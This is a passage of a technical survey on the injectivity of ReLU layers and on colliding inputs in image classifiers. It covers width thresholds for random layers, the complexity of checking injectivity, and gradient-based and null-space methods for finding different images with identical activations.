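The lower bound on width comes from comparing an input with its negative. Some input x has a nonzero inner product with every nonzero row of the weight matrix. Each of these rows has a positive inner product with either x or −x, but not both. The criterion requires each of these two groups of rows to span the input space, so each contains at least d rows, and N ≥ 2d. Adding a bias can't make a layer keep every pair of inputs apart if it doesn't already, so the bound holds for every bias, as Haider and colleagues also prove.

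We can reach this bound by stacking any invertible d × d matrix B on top of −B. The layer then outputs max(Bx, 0) and max(−Bx, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives Bx, and multiplying that by B⁻¹ recovers x. The four-row layer is the case where B is the identity matrix.

Puthawala and colleagues show that, with zero bias, this is essentially the only design that works with exactly 2d units, because each row needs a partner that is a negative multiple of it. For any x that gives no row a zero response, exactly d rows must respond positively to x and the other d to −x. When x crosses the boundary where one row's response changes sign, the count can stay at d only if another row changes sign the opposite way at the same place. A wider layer has more freedom, because adding any rows to such a set of pairs still keeps all inputs apart.

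An injective layer can still have approximate collisions. Puthawala and colleagues prove that, for an injective layer with zero bias, the distance between two sets of activations is at least a positive constant times the distance between the inputs. The constant depends on the smallest factor by which the active rows in any linear region can stretch a vector. In the four-row layer, activations are at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 times as far apart as the inputs, and the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) attain this minimum. If B is nearly singular, however, the constant is close to zero, and distant inputs can have almost the same activations.

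### One input or every input

Random weights don't come in opposite pairs, so a random layer needs more than 2d units. How many more depends on whether the layer must keep one chosen input apart from all others or keep every pair of inputs apart. The standard model draws every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution and sets the biases to zero. Any d rows then span the space with probability 1, so we only need to count active units.

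For an input fixed in advance, each unit is active with probability ½, so a ratio N/d slightly above 2 is enough when d is large. Puthawala and colleagues cite an earlier result that a ratio of 2.1 suffices to invert the layer at a fixed input. With 784 inputs and 1,646 units, for example, we expect 823 active units with a standard deviation of about 20, so the chance that at least 784 are active is about 97%.

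Injectivity requires d active units in every direction, including directions that someone picks after seeing the weights. A classical result by Thomas Cover gives the probability that k random rows all respond negatively to some common direction. It equals the probability that k − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than d heads, which is close to 1 when k is somewhat less than 2d. Someone who knows the weights can therefore pick a direction that switches off nearly 2d units. That direction depends only on those rows, so about half of the remaining N − 2d units are active. If N < 4d, fewer than d units remain active and the layer has collisions.

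A layer can have collisions even if almost none of its inputs collide. Suppose a random layer has 784 input dimensions and 2,352 units, a ratio of 3. By Cover's argument, it almost certainly has collisions. But an input that activates at least 784 units collides with no other input, and on average fewer than one direction in 10⁵⁷ activates under 784. Random sampling would practically never find such a direction, although a linear program could find one from the weights.

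### The threshold for random layers

For a Gaussian layer, the question is therefore how large N/d must be for every direction to have at least d active units. Puthawala and colleagues gave the first bounds, showing that as d grows, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 if the ratio is at most 3.3 and to 1 if it is at least 10.5. They combined Cover's result with union bounds, which add up the probabilities of overlapping events and so tend to be loose. Daniel Paleka and Charles Clum later lowered the upper bound to 9.091. With Afonso Bandeira and Dustin Mixon, they used a heuristic from geometry to conjecture a sharp threshold near 8.34.

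Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, refuted that conjecture by proving that any ratio above about 7.65 is enough. They also connected the problem to statistical physics by treating the number of active units in a direction as its energy, so that the worst direction is the state of lowest energy. Physicists study such minima through a soft minimum,

−(1/β) log(average over all directions u of exp(−β N+(u))),

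in which directions with few active units count for more as β increases. A non-rigorous technique called the replica method gave them a threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982. This prediction depended on two conjectures: that the replica formula is correct, and that the soft minimum approaches the true minimum when d is large.

Stojnic (2024), in *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates*, obtained similar values with a different method, a sequence of increasingly refined comparisons between random processes. The second and third levels of refinement gave 6.7157 and 6.7004.

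Xiaohui Xie proved that a sharp threshold exists in an October 2026 preprint, *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*. Let e(α) be the smallest number of active units in any direction, divided by d, in the limit of large d with N/d = α. Xie proves that this limit exists and that the physicists' formula gives its value. The function e is convex and starts at zero, so it passes 1 at only one ratio, α\*. Replacing one row changes the smallest count by at most 1, so the count in an individual random layer stays close to the average. The probability of injectivity therefore tends to 0 below α\* and to 1 above it. The theorem does not determine what happens at exactly α\*.

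The formula for e describes how the active units in different directions are correlated, using a hierarchy with any number of levels. Any particular choice of hierarchy gives an upper bound on α\*, and deeper hierarchies can give lower bounds of this kind. The values that Xie computed agree with those from the earlier methods:

| Levels in the hierarchy | Upper bound on α\*, computed numerically | Earlier result with the same value |
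|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6477 | Maillard and colleagues' proved bound |
| 1 | 6.7157 | Stojnic's second level |
| 2 | 6.7004 | Stojnic's third level |
| 4 | 6.6987 | |
| 16 | 6.6981 | |

Xie rigorously proves only that the threshold α\* satisfies 4 ≤ α\* < 7. The lower limit comes from Cover's argument, and the upper one from a one-level hierarchy that Xie checked in exact arithmetic. The more precise values come from ordinary floating-point computation. They also bound the threshold only from above, so they can't exclude a much lower value such as 5. Excluding one would require proving that no other hierarchy gives a smaller bound. Maillard and colleagues have a lower estimate of 5.32, but it isn't rigorous either.

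Xie argues that Stojnic's equalities depend on assumptions that his equations don't establish. Even so, the new theorem implies that the same two numbers are upper bounds on the threshold, apart from numerical error. The proof is long and very recent, so its acceptance will depend on other mathematicians checking it. The computed values agree, which supports 6.698 but isn't independent evidence for the proof.

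At the threshold ratio of 6.698, a typical direction has about 3.35d active units, while the worst direction has only about d.

All these results concern the limit of large d. Haider and colleagues tested random layers with 2 to 30 inputs and up to 150 units, and reported that the transition agreed with the prediction. But their estimate includes a correction for sparse sampling whose size they chose by experiment, so the tests only weakly support the exact value.

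### Inputs from a bounded domain

Real inputs are bounded, so a layer may not need 2d units to keep them apart. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a layer with d units, an identity weight matrix and zero biases passes every image through unchanged. On any domain that contains a small ball around at least one of its points, d units are also the minimum, because with fewer units the null space of W causes collisions.

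A suitable bias has the same effect on inputs that can be negative. If a weight row has length 1, its dot product with any input in a ball of radius r around the origin is at least −r. Adding a bias of r to every unit therefore makes every pre-activation nonnegative, and any d linearly independent rows make the layer injective on the ball. The ReLU then changes nothing, so the layer is an affine map there.

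Haider and colleagues give an example in which the ReLU still switches units off. The layer's three weight rows have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. No bias can make this layer injective on the whole plane, because that requires at least four units. But on the disc of radius 1, a bias of ½ on each unit makes it injective. At every point of the disc, at least two of the three pre-activations are zero or more, and any two of the rows span the plane. A smaller common bias would leave only one pre-activation at zero or more at some points.

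How much a smaller domain helps depends on the bias. With zero bias, a layer that has collisions anywhere also has them in a tiny ball around the origin, because multiplying an input by a positive number never changes the sign of a response.

Haider and colleagues prove that the spanning condition guarantees injectivity when the domain is open or convex, but a data set is usually neither. With zero biases, their three-row layer gives the same activations for (½, √3/2) and (−½, √3/2), even though both inputs satisfy the condition. Each satisfies it only by counting a row whose response is exactly zero, and points between them violate it. A safe test for a finite data set is to count only units with positive responses, since their exact values determine the input whenever their rows span the space.

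For a whole domain, Haider and colleagues estimate how low the biases can go by sampling inputs and finding, for each one, the d independent rows that respond most strongly. They then allow for the gaps between samples, which hardly shrink in high dimensions as samples are added. Their approximate formula for the gap with M samples on a sphere is (log M / M)^(1/d), which is still about 0.97 for a trillion samples and d = 784. Their alternative method uses the geometry of the rows instead of samples. If it succeeds, the layer is guaranteed to be injective, but it can miss some injective layers.

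### Several layers

A network is injective if all of its layers are. The first layer has to be injective, but later layers only have to separate the activations that can reach them. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of an injective layer followed by a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. The second layer isn't injective on all inputs, but it receives only non-negative numbers, which it copies unchanged.

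A ReLU network can be injective without doubling its width at every layer. Puthawala and colleagues use an argument based on random projections to show that doubling the dimension once, from the network's input to its output, is enough. Their result applies to suitably constructed networks and does not guarantee that every network of that width is injective.

Applying the single-layer threshold at each layer of a deep Gaussian network would require widths that grow roughly as 6.7ᴸ for L layers. Maillard and colleagues report that Paleka and Clum proved a much better bound, showing that a width of d(C₁ + C₂ L log L) is enough at layer L for some constants C₁ and C₂.

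In *Deep ReLU networks*, Stojnic (2024) calculated upper bounds of 6.70, 8.27, 9.49 and 10.12 units per network input for layers one to four, with each layer as narrow as his earlier bounds allow. The fourth layer is about 7% wider than the third. For the second layer, he looks for a width at which every input leaves at least 2d units active. This is enough because the first layer's outputs lie in pieces of at most d dimensions, so the difference between two outputs lies in a space of at most 2d dimensions, and 2d random rows can detect any nonzero vector in such a space. The exact threshold for two or more layers remains unknown.

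### How hard it is to check a given layer

For particular weights, we could check the spanning criterion in each linear region, but the number of regions can grow exponentially. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even with zero biases and at most two nonzero weights per row. When a layer is not injective, a region whose active rows don't span the space serves as a short proof. But no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

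The proof turns a problem about directed graphs into a ReLU layer. Each node gets a number. One node's number is fixed at zero, and the others are the layer's inputs. For each arrow from node i to node j, the layer has a unit that computes max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0), which is active if the number increases along the arrow. When the numbers are all different, the arrows with inactive units all point from larger to smaller numbers, so they can't form a loop.

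Each active unit gives the difference between two nodes' numbers. If the active units' arrows connect the whole graph, ignoring direction, we can work out every number starting from the node fixed at zero. If they don't, we can shift all the numbers in a disconnected part by the same small amount without changing any activation. The layer therefore has a collision exactly when removing some loop-free set of arrows disconnects the graph. Froese and colleagues prove that this graph problem is NP-hard.

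The four-row layer corresponds to a graph in which two nodes each have one arrow to the fixed node and one from it. To disconnect either node, we would have to remove both of its arrows. Those arrows form a loop, so the layer has no collisions.

Checking is feasible when d is small, even if the layer has many units. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm for zero biases that looks for an input for which the rows with non-negative responses fail to span the space. It starts with all inputs as candidates. At each step, it either finds such an input or identifies at most d + 1 rows such that every remaining candidate gets a non-negative response from at least one of them. It tries each of these rows in turn, keeping only the candidates for which that row's response is non-negative. Every choice adds an independent row, so no branch needs more than d choices.

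The running time is at most (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the problem. For d = 5 the first factor is 7,776, but for d = 784 it is about 10²²⁷⁰. Deciding injectivity is at least as hard for deep networks as for a single layer. Froese and colleagues leave open whether every collision in a deep network can be proved by a short certificate.

### Trained classifiers

Most of this theory concerns layers wider than their input, but classifiers eventually compress their inputs. The first layer of Li and colleagues' MNIST network has 256 units. It would need at least 1,568 to be injective on unrestricted inputs and at least 784 to be injective on images.

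Other classifiers widen the data first. For example, the first layer of VGG-16 turns 150,528 input values into about 3.2 million activations, roughly 21 times as many. We can't use the Gaussian threshold to determine whether this layer is injective, because the layer applies the same small filters at every position, so its rows aren't independent, and because training changes the weights. Even if this layer had no collisions, the later reduction to 1,000 logits would still give some different inputs the same logits.

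Injectivity is also a yes-or-no property of a layer over all possible inputs. A single pair of colliding noise patterns makes a layer non-injective, even if no two photographs ever collide. We can't use the theorems to determine whether a particular photograph collides with other inputs, how far away those inputs are, or whether a person would give them the same label, because the answers depend on the trained weights and the chosen image.

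## How are colliding images found at a hidden ReLU layer?

We can find a colliding image by starting from any image and adjusting its pixels until a chosen layer's activations nearly match those for a target image. Li and colleagues do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces a loss. Training adjusts a network's weights the same way, but here the weights stay fixed. Their search also pushes one inactive unit as far below zero as possible. Repeating it with other units gives colliding images that differ from one another.

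### The loss

The search needs a trained network, one of its ReLU layers, a target image t and a starting image, which can be the target itself or a picture of something else. Running the network on t shows which of the layer's units are active and what their values are. We then pick one inactive unit, i, and alter the image u to reduce

αL₊(u) + βL₋(u),

where α and β are positive constants that set the balance. If zⱼ(u) is the pre-activation of unit j for the image u, the two parts are

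L₊(u) = ½ Σ (zⱼ(u) − zⱼ(t))², summed over the units that are active at t, and

L₋(u) = zᵢ(u) + Σ |zⱼ(u)|, summed over the inactive units other than i.

L₊ penalises any active unit whose value differs from the target's. In L₋, the term zᵢ(u) has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling as unit i's pre-activation becomes more negative. This doesn't harm the collision, since the unit still outputs zero. The absolute values keep the other inactive units' pre-activations near zero. Only a positive value would break the collision, but the loss penalises negative values too because the goal is to find corners of the colliding set. At a corner, many of the inequalities that define the set are equalities, so the corresponding inactive units have pre-activations of exactly zero.

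When the loss stops falling, Li and colleagues keep the image as one corner and repeat the search with another inactive unit. They then mix the corners in random proportions to produce more colliding images.

The search always changes pixels, even when the layer is deep in the network, because gradients can pass back through all the earlier layers. Each result therefore comes from an actual input, so the search avoids points in a deeper layer's colliding set that no input can reach.

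### A search small enough to check by hand

The three-unit layer from the earlier examples has pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. For the target (2, −1), the colliding set is the segment from (2, 0) to (2, −2). If we push the second unit, with α = 100 and β = 1, the loss is

50(x₁ − 2)² + x₂ + |x₁ + x₂|.

Gradient descent with small steps starts from the target, lowers x₂ until the third unit reaches zero, and settles near (2.01, −2.01). The activations there are (2.01, 0, 0), compared with (2, 0, 0) for the target. If we push the third unit instead, the search settles near (2.01, 0), at the other end of the segment.

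The error of 0.01 is β/α. The squared error has almost no slope near a perfect match, while the reward for making a unit more negative has a constant slope, so the search pushes the unit further negative even though this leaves a small mismatch. A larger α makes the mismatch smaller but doesn't generally remove it. The objective therefore makes the collisions approximate, even without rounding or early stopping.

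An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper asked whether the loss always has its minimum at a corner or whether we can only hope that it is close to one. In the small example, the minimum can be elsewhere. When we push the third unit, the loss is 50(x₁ − 2)² − x₁ − x₂ + |x₂|, and for positive x₂ the last two terms cancel. A search that starts at (3, 1) moves to (2.01, 1) and stops, because changing x₂ does not affect the loss there. The activations at that point are (2.01, 1, 0), which is not a collision. The loss may also have no minimum. If the second row of weights were (0, 2), pushing the second unit would reduce the loss forever while the third unit became more and more active.

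We can easily detect these failures by comparing activations after the search. At the first layer we can also avoid them, because the conditions for a collision are linear in the pixels. A linear program can minimise zᵢ subject to exactly those conditions and the limits on pixel values. Some corner of the permitted set will attain the minimum. At deeper layers the pre-activations are only piecewise linear in the pixels, so a single linear program covers only one linear region.

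### Why matching activations stops at the boundary

A simpler loss would be the squared distance between the two sets of activations, ½‖F(u) − F(t)‖². Researchers had used similar losses before 2019 for code inversion, which reconstructs an image from its activations to show what information a layer retains. The reconstructions often look like members of the target's class. Code inversion usually adds a penalty on unnatural images, such as those with a lot of fine-grained noise, and researchers had conjectured in earlier papers that this penalty explains the resemblance.

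Li and colleagues offer another explanation. The activations are constant throughout the colliding set, so the gradient of the matching loss is zero there and nothing moves the search further in. In the three-unit example, a search that starts at (3, 1) and only matches activations approaches (2, 0), where the colliding segment begins, but never reaches (2, −2), where the loss is also zero. Li and colleagues conjecture that images near the set's boundary may happen to resemble the target's class, while those near its centre need not.

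Pushing a unit takes the search to different parts of the boundary, which includes the corners, so it doesn't by itself lead to the centre. Mixing the results gives images in between. In support of their conjecture, Li and colleagues point to colliding images that contain little fine-grained noise and still don't resemble the target's class. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would run both losses from the same starting images and compare the results.

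### The 2019 experiments

Li and colleagues ran the search on their small MNIST network and on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In each experiment, they drew 2,000 random mixtures of the corners, and the network assigned all of them to the target's class. The table gives the results from the main text. Probabilities are for the predicted class, and distances are averages.

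| Network and starting image | Target's probability | Mixtures' probability | Distance between corners | Distance between dataset images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from the target 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 10.21 | 13.0% |
| MNIST, from a different image | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 10.21 | 12.5% |
| VGG-16, from a different image | 0.993 | 0.995 | 4,906.56 | 37,538.22 | 13.1% |
| VGG-16 with patches, church to itself | 0.952 | 0.877 | 8,597.34 | 37,538.22 | 22.9% |
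| VGG-16 with patches, church to cleaver | 0.999 | 0.800 | 9,587.92 | 37,538.22 | 25.5% |

The paper concludes that such sets exist near practically every example tried. The main text shows only one MNIST target and a few ImageNet targets, with more in an appendix, and the claim comes without a count of attempts and failures. The missing count hardly matters for the MNIST layer, because the layer's dimensions guarantee collisions if pixel values are unrestricted. For VGG-16, a success rate over many randomly chosen pairs of images would be much better evidence that the search works in general.

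### What the MNIST result adds

Li and colleagues searched for collisions at the first hidden layer of the MNIST network, which has a test accuracy of 96.64%, with an image of a 7 as the target. They ran one set of searches starting from the 7 itself and another starting from a different image. In each set, they pushed five units in turn.

The five images in the first set are still recognisable as 7s but harder to make out than the target. Li and colleagues argue that the network should therefore be less confident about them. The images in the second set are clearly not 7s, so the predicted class is wrong as well.

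At the first layer, a target has only one colliding set, which is convex, although the paper describes the two sets as separate polytopes. Apart from the small mismatches, both groups of images belong to this one set, so a mixture of images from the two groups would also collide with the target. We could fade gradually from a noisy 7 to an image that isn't a 7, and the network's response would change only slightly.

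Without limits on pixel values, the colliding set also has no corners at this layer. It extends infinitely along the weight matrix's null space, which has at least 528 dimensions, so it contains entire straight lines, and a convex polyhedron that contains a line has no corners. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 creates corners, but the loss has no term for those limits. The five "corners" in each set are best understood as five colliding images, each found by pushing a different unit.

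Collisions should be common even within the pixel limits, although these limits could in principle rule out many of the collisions that the null space guarantees. About 630 of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST digit are completely black, so they can only become brighter. If the weights were random, Cover's result from the previous section would apply to the 630 columns of W for those pixels. The chance that every way of brightening them changes at least one of the 256 pre-activations would then be about one in a million. This calculation doesn't show how large the changes to the pixels can be.

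Since the null space alone produces so many collisions, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ReLU. We can partly separate the two effects by considering how the search moves. The loss depends on the image only through Wu + b, so each gradient step adds some combination of the rows of W. The null space is perpendicular to all of those rows. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the part of the starting image that lies in the null space. (Clipping pixel values, or scaling each pixel's steps separately as some optimisers do, would change it somewhat.)

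This has different consequences for the two distances that matter here:

- **Between corners.** Images found from the same start share their null-space part, so they can differ only in ways that change some pre-activations. If the active units match, these changes are in the inactive units, where ReLU hides them. The distances of 1.33 and 1.28 therefore mainly reflect ReLU.
- **From the target.** An image found from a different start keeps the null-space part of that start. If the null space were in a random position, it would contain on average 528/784 of the squared distance between the start and the target. For two MNIST images at the average distance of 10.21, this part alone has a length of about 8.4.

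The distance from the target matters more when the search starts from another class, because it shows how different an image can be from a 7 while the network still classifies it as a 7. Li and colleagues' results table gives only the distances between corners. If the estimate of 8.4 is roughly right, those distances greatly understate how far apart colliding images can be, but most of the larger distance comes from the weights rather than from ReLU. Adding the null-space part of the difference to the target would produce a distant colliding image without any search.

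The 2,000 mixtures add little evidence at this layer because convexity ensures that every mixture matches the target at least as closely as the worst corner. Five points also span at most four dimensions, while the colliding set has at least 528. The mixtures cover only a small part of those four dimensions. If the five corners are equally spaced and all mixing proportions are equally likely, a typical mixture is about 0.34 from their centre, which is roughly 3% of the average distance between MNIST images. The reported probability of 1.0 is also an imprecise measure, because quite different logits can give softmax values that round to 1.0.

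### What the ImageNet result adds

For VGG-16, Li and colleagues used fc6, the first fully connected layer. Across their unrestricted searches on ImageNet, the mixtures were assigned to the target's class with probabilities of 0.963 to 0.996, and the corners were 12% to 24% as far apart as typical ImageNet images.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ReLU either. The network's input has 150,528 values and fc6 has 4,096 units, so within any one linear region, the input can change along at least 146,432 dimensions without changing any of fc6's pre-activations. ReLU may enlarge the set of colliding inputs, but fc6 would have exact collisions even without its ReLU.

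The mixtures are a more meaningful test here than on MNIST, because at a deep layer convexity no longer guarantees that they collide. The result suggests that the images between the corners stay in the same colliding region, or close to it. But the test checks only the network's predictions, and ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the same class might also keep that class when mixed, particularly if they all started from the same image. Testing mixtures of those would be a useful comparison. The paper's tables list neither distances between activations nor a tolerance for an approximate collision. A natural standard would have been the smallest distance between the features of any two training images, which Shafahi and colleagues used in their poisoning experiment.

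The corners in the unrestricted searches look almost the same to a person, although they are far apart numerically. Their average distance of 4,906.56 corresponds to a change of about 13 levels per colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see when spread over an image as fine-grained noise. The network is arguably right to ignore such differences. Li and colleagues reply that this argument applies only to the differences between corners, because the target itself looks very different from images that the search reached from another class.

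### Restricting the search to pieces of real images

To find corners that look different from one another, Li and colleagues built each image from pieces of real photographs instead of changing pixels directly. They cut a random 10% of the images in each ImageNet class into 37,011,074 overlapping patches of 32 × 32 pixels. They then divided the starting image into patches of the same size and, for each one, retrieved the k most similar patches from the collection.

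The search uses the same loss as before but changes only the proportions in which these patches are mixed. A softmax keeps the proportions at every pixel between 0 and 1 and summing to 1, so the pixel values stay within the range of the original photographs. Because the search can use only patches that resemble the starting image, it has much less freedom to add fine-grained noise.

Li and colleagues started from a photograph of a church and searched for collisions with two targets, the church itself and a cleaver. The differences between the corners were easier to see, though the paper still adds a column of boxes to mark them. All 2,000 mixtures again received the target's class.

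The probabilities show that these collisions are looser. If the features at fc6 were identical, the predicted probability would be identical too. For the cleaver, it falls from 0.999 for the target to 0.800 for the mixtures, or from odds of about 1,000 to 1 to 4 to 1. The paper gives no separate probabilities for the corners, so we can't tell whether the mismatch was already present in them or came from the mixing.

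Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that traces of the target are visible in the corners, even in the patch experiment, and questioned whether the network was so wrong to give the two images similar features. This objection is strongest when the search has to change the image a lot. If the search starts with a church and adds faint parts of a cleaver, the network may be responding to real evidence of a cleaver. A confidence of 0.800 would still be surprising for an image that looks mainly like a church. Asking people to label the colliding images without seeing the target could settle the matter.

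### Searches that find exact collisions

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, replace gradient descent with a sequence of convex optimisation problems. They take two images from different classes and look for the smallest ε for which moving each image by at most ε can make their activations equal. Moving both images to their midpoint makes them identical, so ε is at most half the distance between them.

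Their search starts from this midpoint and records which units are active there. With that pattern fixed, the conditions for a collision are linear, so a solver can find the smallest ε exactly. If the solution shows that a unit has a pre-activation of zero for both altered images and prevents ε from shrinking further, the search switches that unit's state and solves the new problem. It stops when no such switch remains or ε no longer falls.

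Their example is a layer with two units, max(x₁, 0) and max(x₂, 0), and the inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5). Half the distance between these inputs is about 6.02. At the midpoint, (5, −0.5), only the first unit is active, so the altered inputs need the same x₁ but can each have any x₂ ≤ 0. The best choice moves (1, 4) to (4, 0) and (9, −5) to (4, −5). Each input moves a distance of 5, and both give the activations (4, 0).

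This search eventually stops because it never returns to the same activation pattern, but it may stop at a local minimum, and the number of steps has no polynomial bound. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a modified version of Auto-PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, and found it far less effective. They don't give figures, and the comparison didn't test Li and colleagues' loss, but it suggests that gradient descent can miss many collisions.

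Bhagoji and colleagues also separated the effects of the weights and of ReLU, which the 2019 experiments didn't do. They trained networks with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units on two-class problems from MNIST. For each ε, they recorded which pairs of images from opposite classes they could make collide, and calculated the lowest loss that any classifier using those features could achieve. The linear part of the first layer raised this minimum loss, and adding the ReLU raised it considerably further. They have an exact formula for the smallest ε at which a pair collides after the linear part, but with ReLU their search may overestimate it. The comparison can therefore understate the effect of the first ReLU but not exaggerate it.

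Bhagoji and colleagues say the method would need to be considerably faster for the much deeper networks used on ImageNet. Their framework also can't handle networks with attention, which most recent image classifiers use.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

In the most direct recent follow-up to the 2019 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues describe Li and colleagues' search as heuristic and instead construct exact collisions from the null space of the first layer's weights. They don't repeat the 2019 experiments, but demonstrate their method on other networks, including ResNet-50. They find no null space in VGG-16's first layer, so their method can't reproduce the VGG-16 results. Using a later layer would require solving a system of nonlinear equations for the image, which they leave aside.

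Gradient descent on pixels has no direct equivalent when inputs can take only two values. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) fixes a set of examples and looks for two binary weight vectors that produce matching labels on every example. Swapping weights and inputs doesn't change their dot product, so this is the same problem as finding two binary inputs that collide at a layer whose weight rows are the examples.

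The simplest search starts from a random binary vector and flips one entry. With d entries and N labels, the expected number of flips that give a collision is d·Jᴺ, where J is the probability that one flip leaves one label unchanged. If the labels are the signs of random dot products and d and N are both 1,000, J is about 0.98 and the expected number is below one in 100,000. Unlike a binary entry, a pixel value can change by an amount small enough that every unit whose pre-activation is strictly below zero stays inactive.

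Benedetti and colleagues give a more effective search for binary inputs when the activation function is constant above some threshold. The search builds two vectors of +1s and −1s together. The vectors have opposite signs in an initial block of coordinates, so they differ, and the same sign in every later coordinate. For each unit, the algorithm tracks the lower of the two pre-activations, and it chooses the later signs to raise these minimums. Once every minimum is above the threshold, every unit outputs the same constant for both vectors.

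Li and colleagues' search also uses the flat part of an activation function, but it starts with a target and has to match the values of the target's active units. Benedetti and colleagues' algorithm can choose both members of the colliding pair. For hash functions, cryptographers call Benedetti and colleagues' kind of task finding a collision and Li and colleagues' kind finding a second preimage. Finding a second preimage is at least as hard, since any solution is also a collision.

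## Can collisions come from the weights alone?

The weights alone can produce collisions. Adding a vector φ from the null space of the first layer's weight matrix W to an image x changes the image but none of the pre-activations, so the two images collide whatever the activation function. In May 2022, Ozbulak and colleagues posted a method that uses this fact to search for colliding images, and a revised version appeared in Scientific Reports in February 2026. They shifted their focus from activation functions to weights because newer networks often replace ReLU but still have trainable weights.

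The argument is sound for fully connected first layers and for vision transformers, which cut an image into separate square patches. For ResNet-50, the paper's first illustration, the algebra's result for one patch does not establish the paper's claim about a whole image.

### The rank argument and the search

The null space of W has dimension d minus the rank of W. This dimension is at least d − N, so a first layer with fewer units than inputs always has collisions. Ozbulak and colleagues state the condition in terms of eigenvalues. The null space contains a nonzero vector exactly when zero is an eigenvalue of WᵀW, because φᵀWᵀWφ is the squared length of Wφ.

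Their null-space search computes a basis for the null space, picks a basis vector φ and returns x + βφ, where β sets the size of the change. For example, if a layer has three inputs and the weight rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), its null space consists of the multiples of φ = (2, −2, 1). With zero biases, the input (3, 4, 5) has pre-activations 7 and 14. For β = 2, the search returns (7, 0, 7), which has the same pre-activations.

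The search needs no target, loss or gradient descent. It works for any task, since a segmentation model passes its input through a first layer just as a classifier does, and shortcuts around later layers don't affect it. But it gives less control over the result than Li and colleagues' search. Instead of turning an image of a church into one of a cleaver, a randomly chosen φ adds a pattern to the image, usually resembling noise or coloured texture.

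Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the same directions in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*. Any change to the input of a linear layer splits into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part affects the output. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. They claim to demonstrate such "harmless perturbations" for the first time, but the 2022 preprint already contained them, and *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) had pointed out that a network gives the same output for two samples that differ only by a null-space component.

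### Why later layers are harder

Suppose instead that φ lies in the null space of the weights at layer k. Adding φ to the layer's input changes nothing after it, but that input is a list of activations rather than an image. To get a colliding image, we have to find an x′ that solves

Fₖ₋₁(x′) = Fₖ₋₁(x) + φ.

This equation is nonlinear in x′ and may have no solution. For example, the injective four-row layer outputs the positive and negative parts of x₁ and x₂, and a second layer can recover x₁ and x₂ from them. The second layer has four inputs and two outputs, so its null space has two dimensions and contains (1, 0, 1, 0). Adding that vector to the first layer's output would make both the positive and negative parts of x₁ nonzero, which no input can do. The whole network returns its input unchanged, so it has no collisions.

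That example contradicts a lemma in the preprint by Ozbulak and colleagues, which stated that collisions are inevitable if any layer in a network has fewer outputs than inputs. The published version restricts the theorem to the first layer. For a collision at a later layer, it is sufficient that Fₖ₋₁(x) lies in the interior of the set of values the earlier layers can produce, because adding a small enough multiple of φ to Fₖ₋₁(x) then gives another value in that set.

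The condition is of little use after a ReLU. If one of the earlier units outputs zero, lowering that value slightly would make it negative, which a ReLU cannot output, so the point is on the boundary of the reachable set. The reachable set also has no interior whenever the earlier layer has more activations than the image has pixel values.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to work with features and never convert them back to pixels. *SING* (2026) removes the null-space part of an image's features at the end of a classifier, which leaves the class scores unchanged, and compares the result with the original in a model that relates images to words.

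### The survey of 19 networks

Ozbulak and colleagues computed null spaces for 19 trained image models: ten classifiers, five segmentation models and four models that locate objects. Fifteen of them have a null space in the first layer. In most of these models, the first layer applies one small weight matrix to every patch of the image, and the reported dimension is that of this matrix's null space. The table lists their figures beside the layer sizes in the models' standard designs.

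| Network | Values per patch (d) | Outputs per patch (N) | Minimum from shape (d − N, or 0) | Reported null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 64 | 299 | 299 |
| ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 | 64 | 83 | 84 |
| VGG-16 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-Base | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 768 | 0 | 13 |
| ViT-Large | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |

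The shape of the layer explains nearly all of these numbers. ResNet-50 has one more null-space dimension than its shape requires, so one of its 64 filters is a linear combination of the other 63. ViT-Base is the exception, because its matrix is square and need not have a null space. Its 13 dimensions come from training or from the numerical test for zero, and the paper gives no tolerance for that test. For a matrix of this size, a common single-precision default would treat a direction as part of the null space if the matrix stretches it by less than about a ten-thousandth of its largest stretch. If the paper's tolerance was similar, the layer may still respond slightly to some of the 13 directions, and a large β would make that response noticeable.

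At least one entry in the survey looks wrong. It lists 84 dimensions for MobileNet-V3, whose standard first layer takes 3 × 3 patches and has only 27 inputs. The number matches a ResNet, so the tested model probably had a ResNet as its first stage.

The survey also counts the null spaces of later layers. In VGG-16, 15 of the 16 weight matrices have a null space, and together these have 53,357 dimensions. They contain directions in activation space, and the paper rightly calls the resulting collisions potential, since each would require a solution to the equation above.

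### From a patch to a whole image

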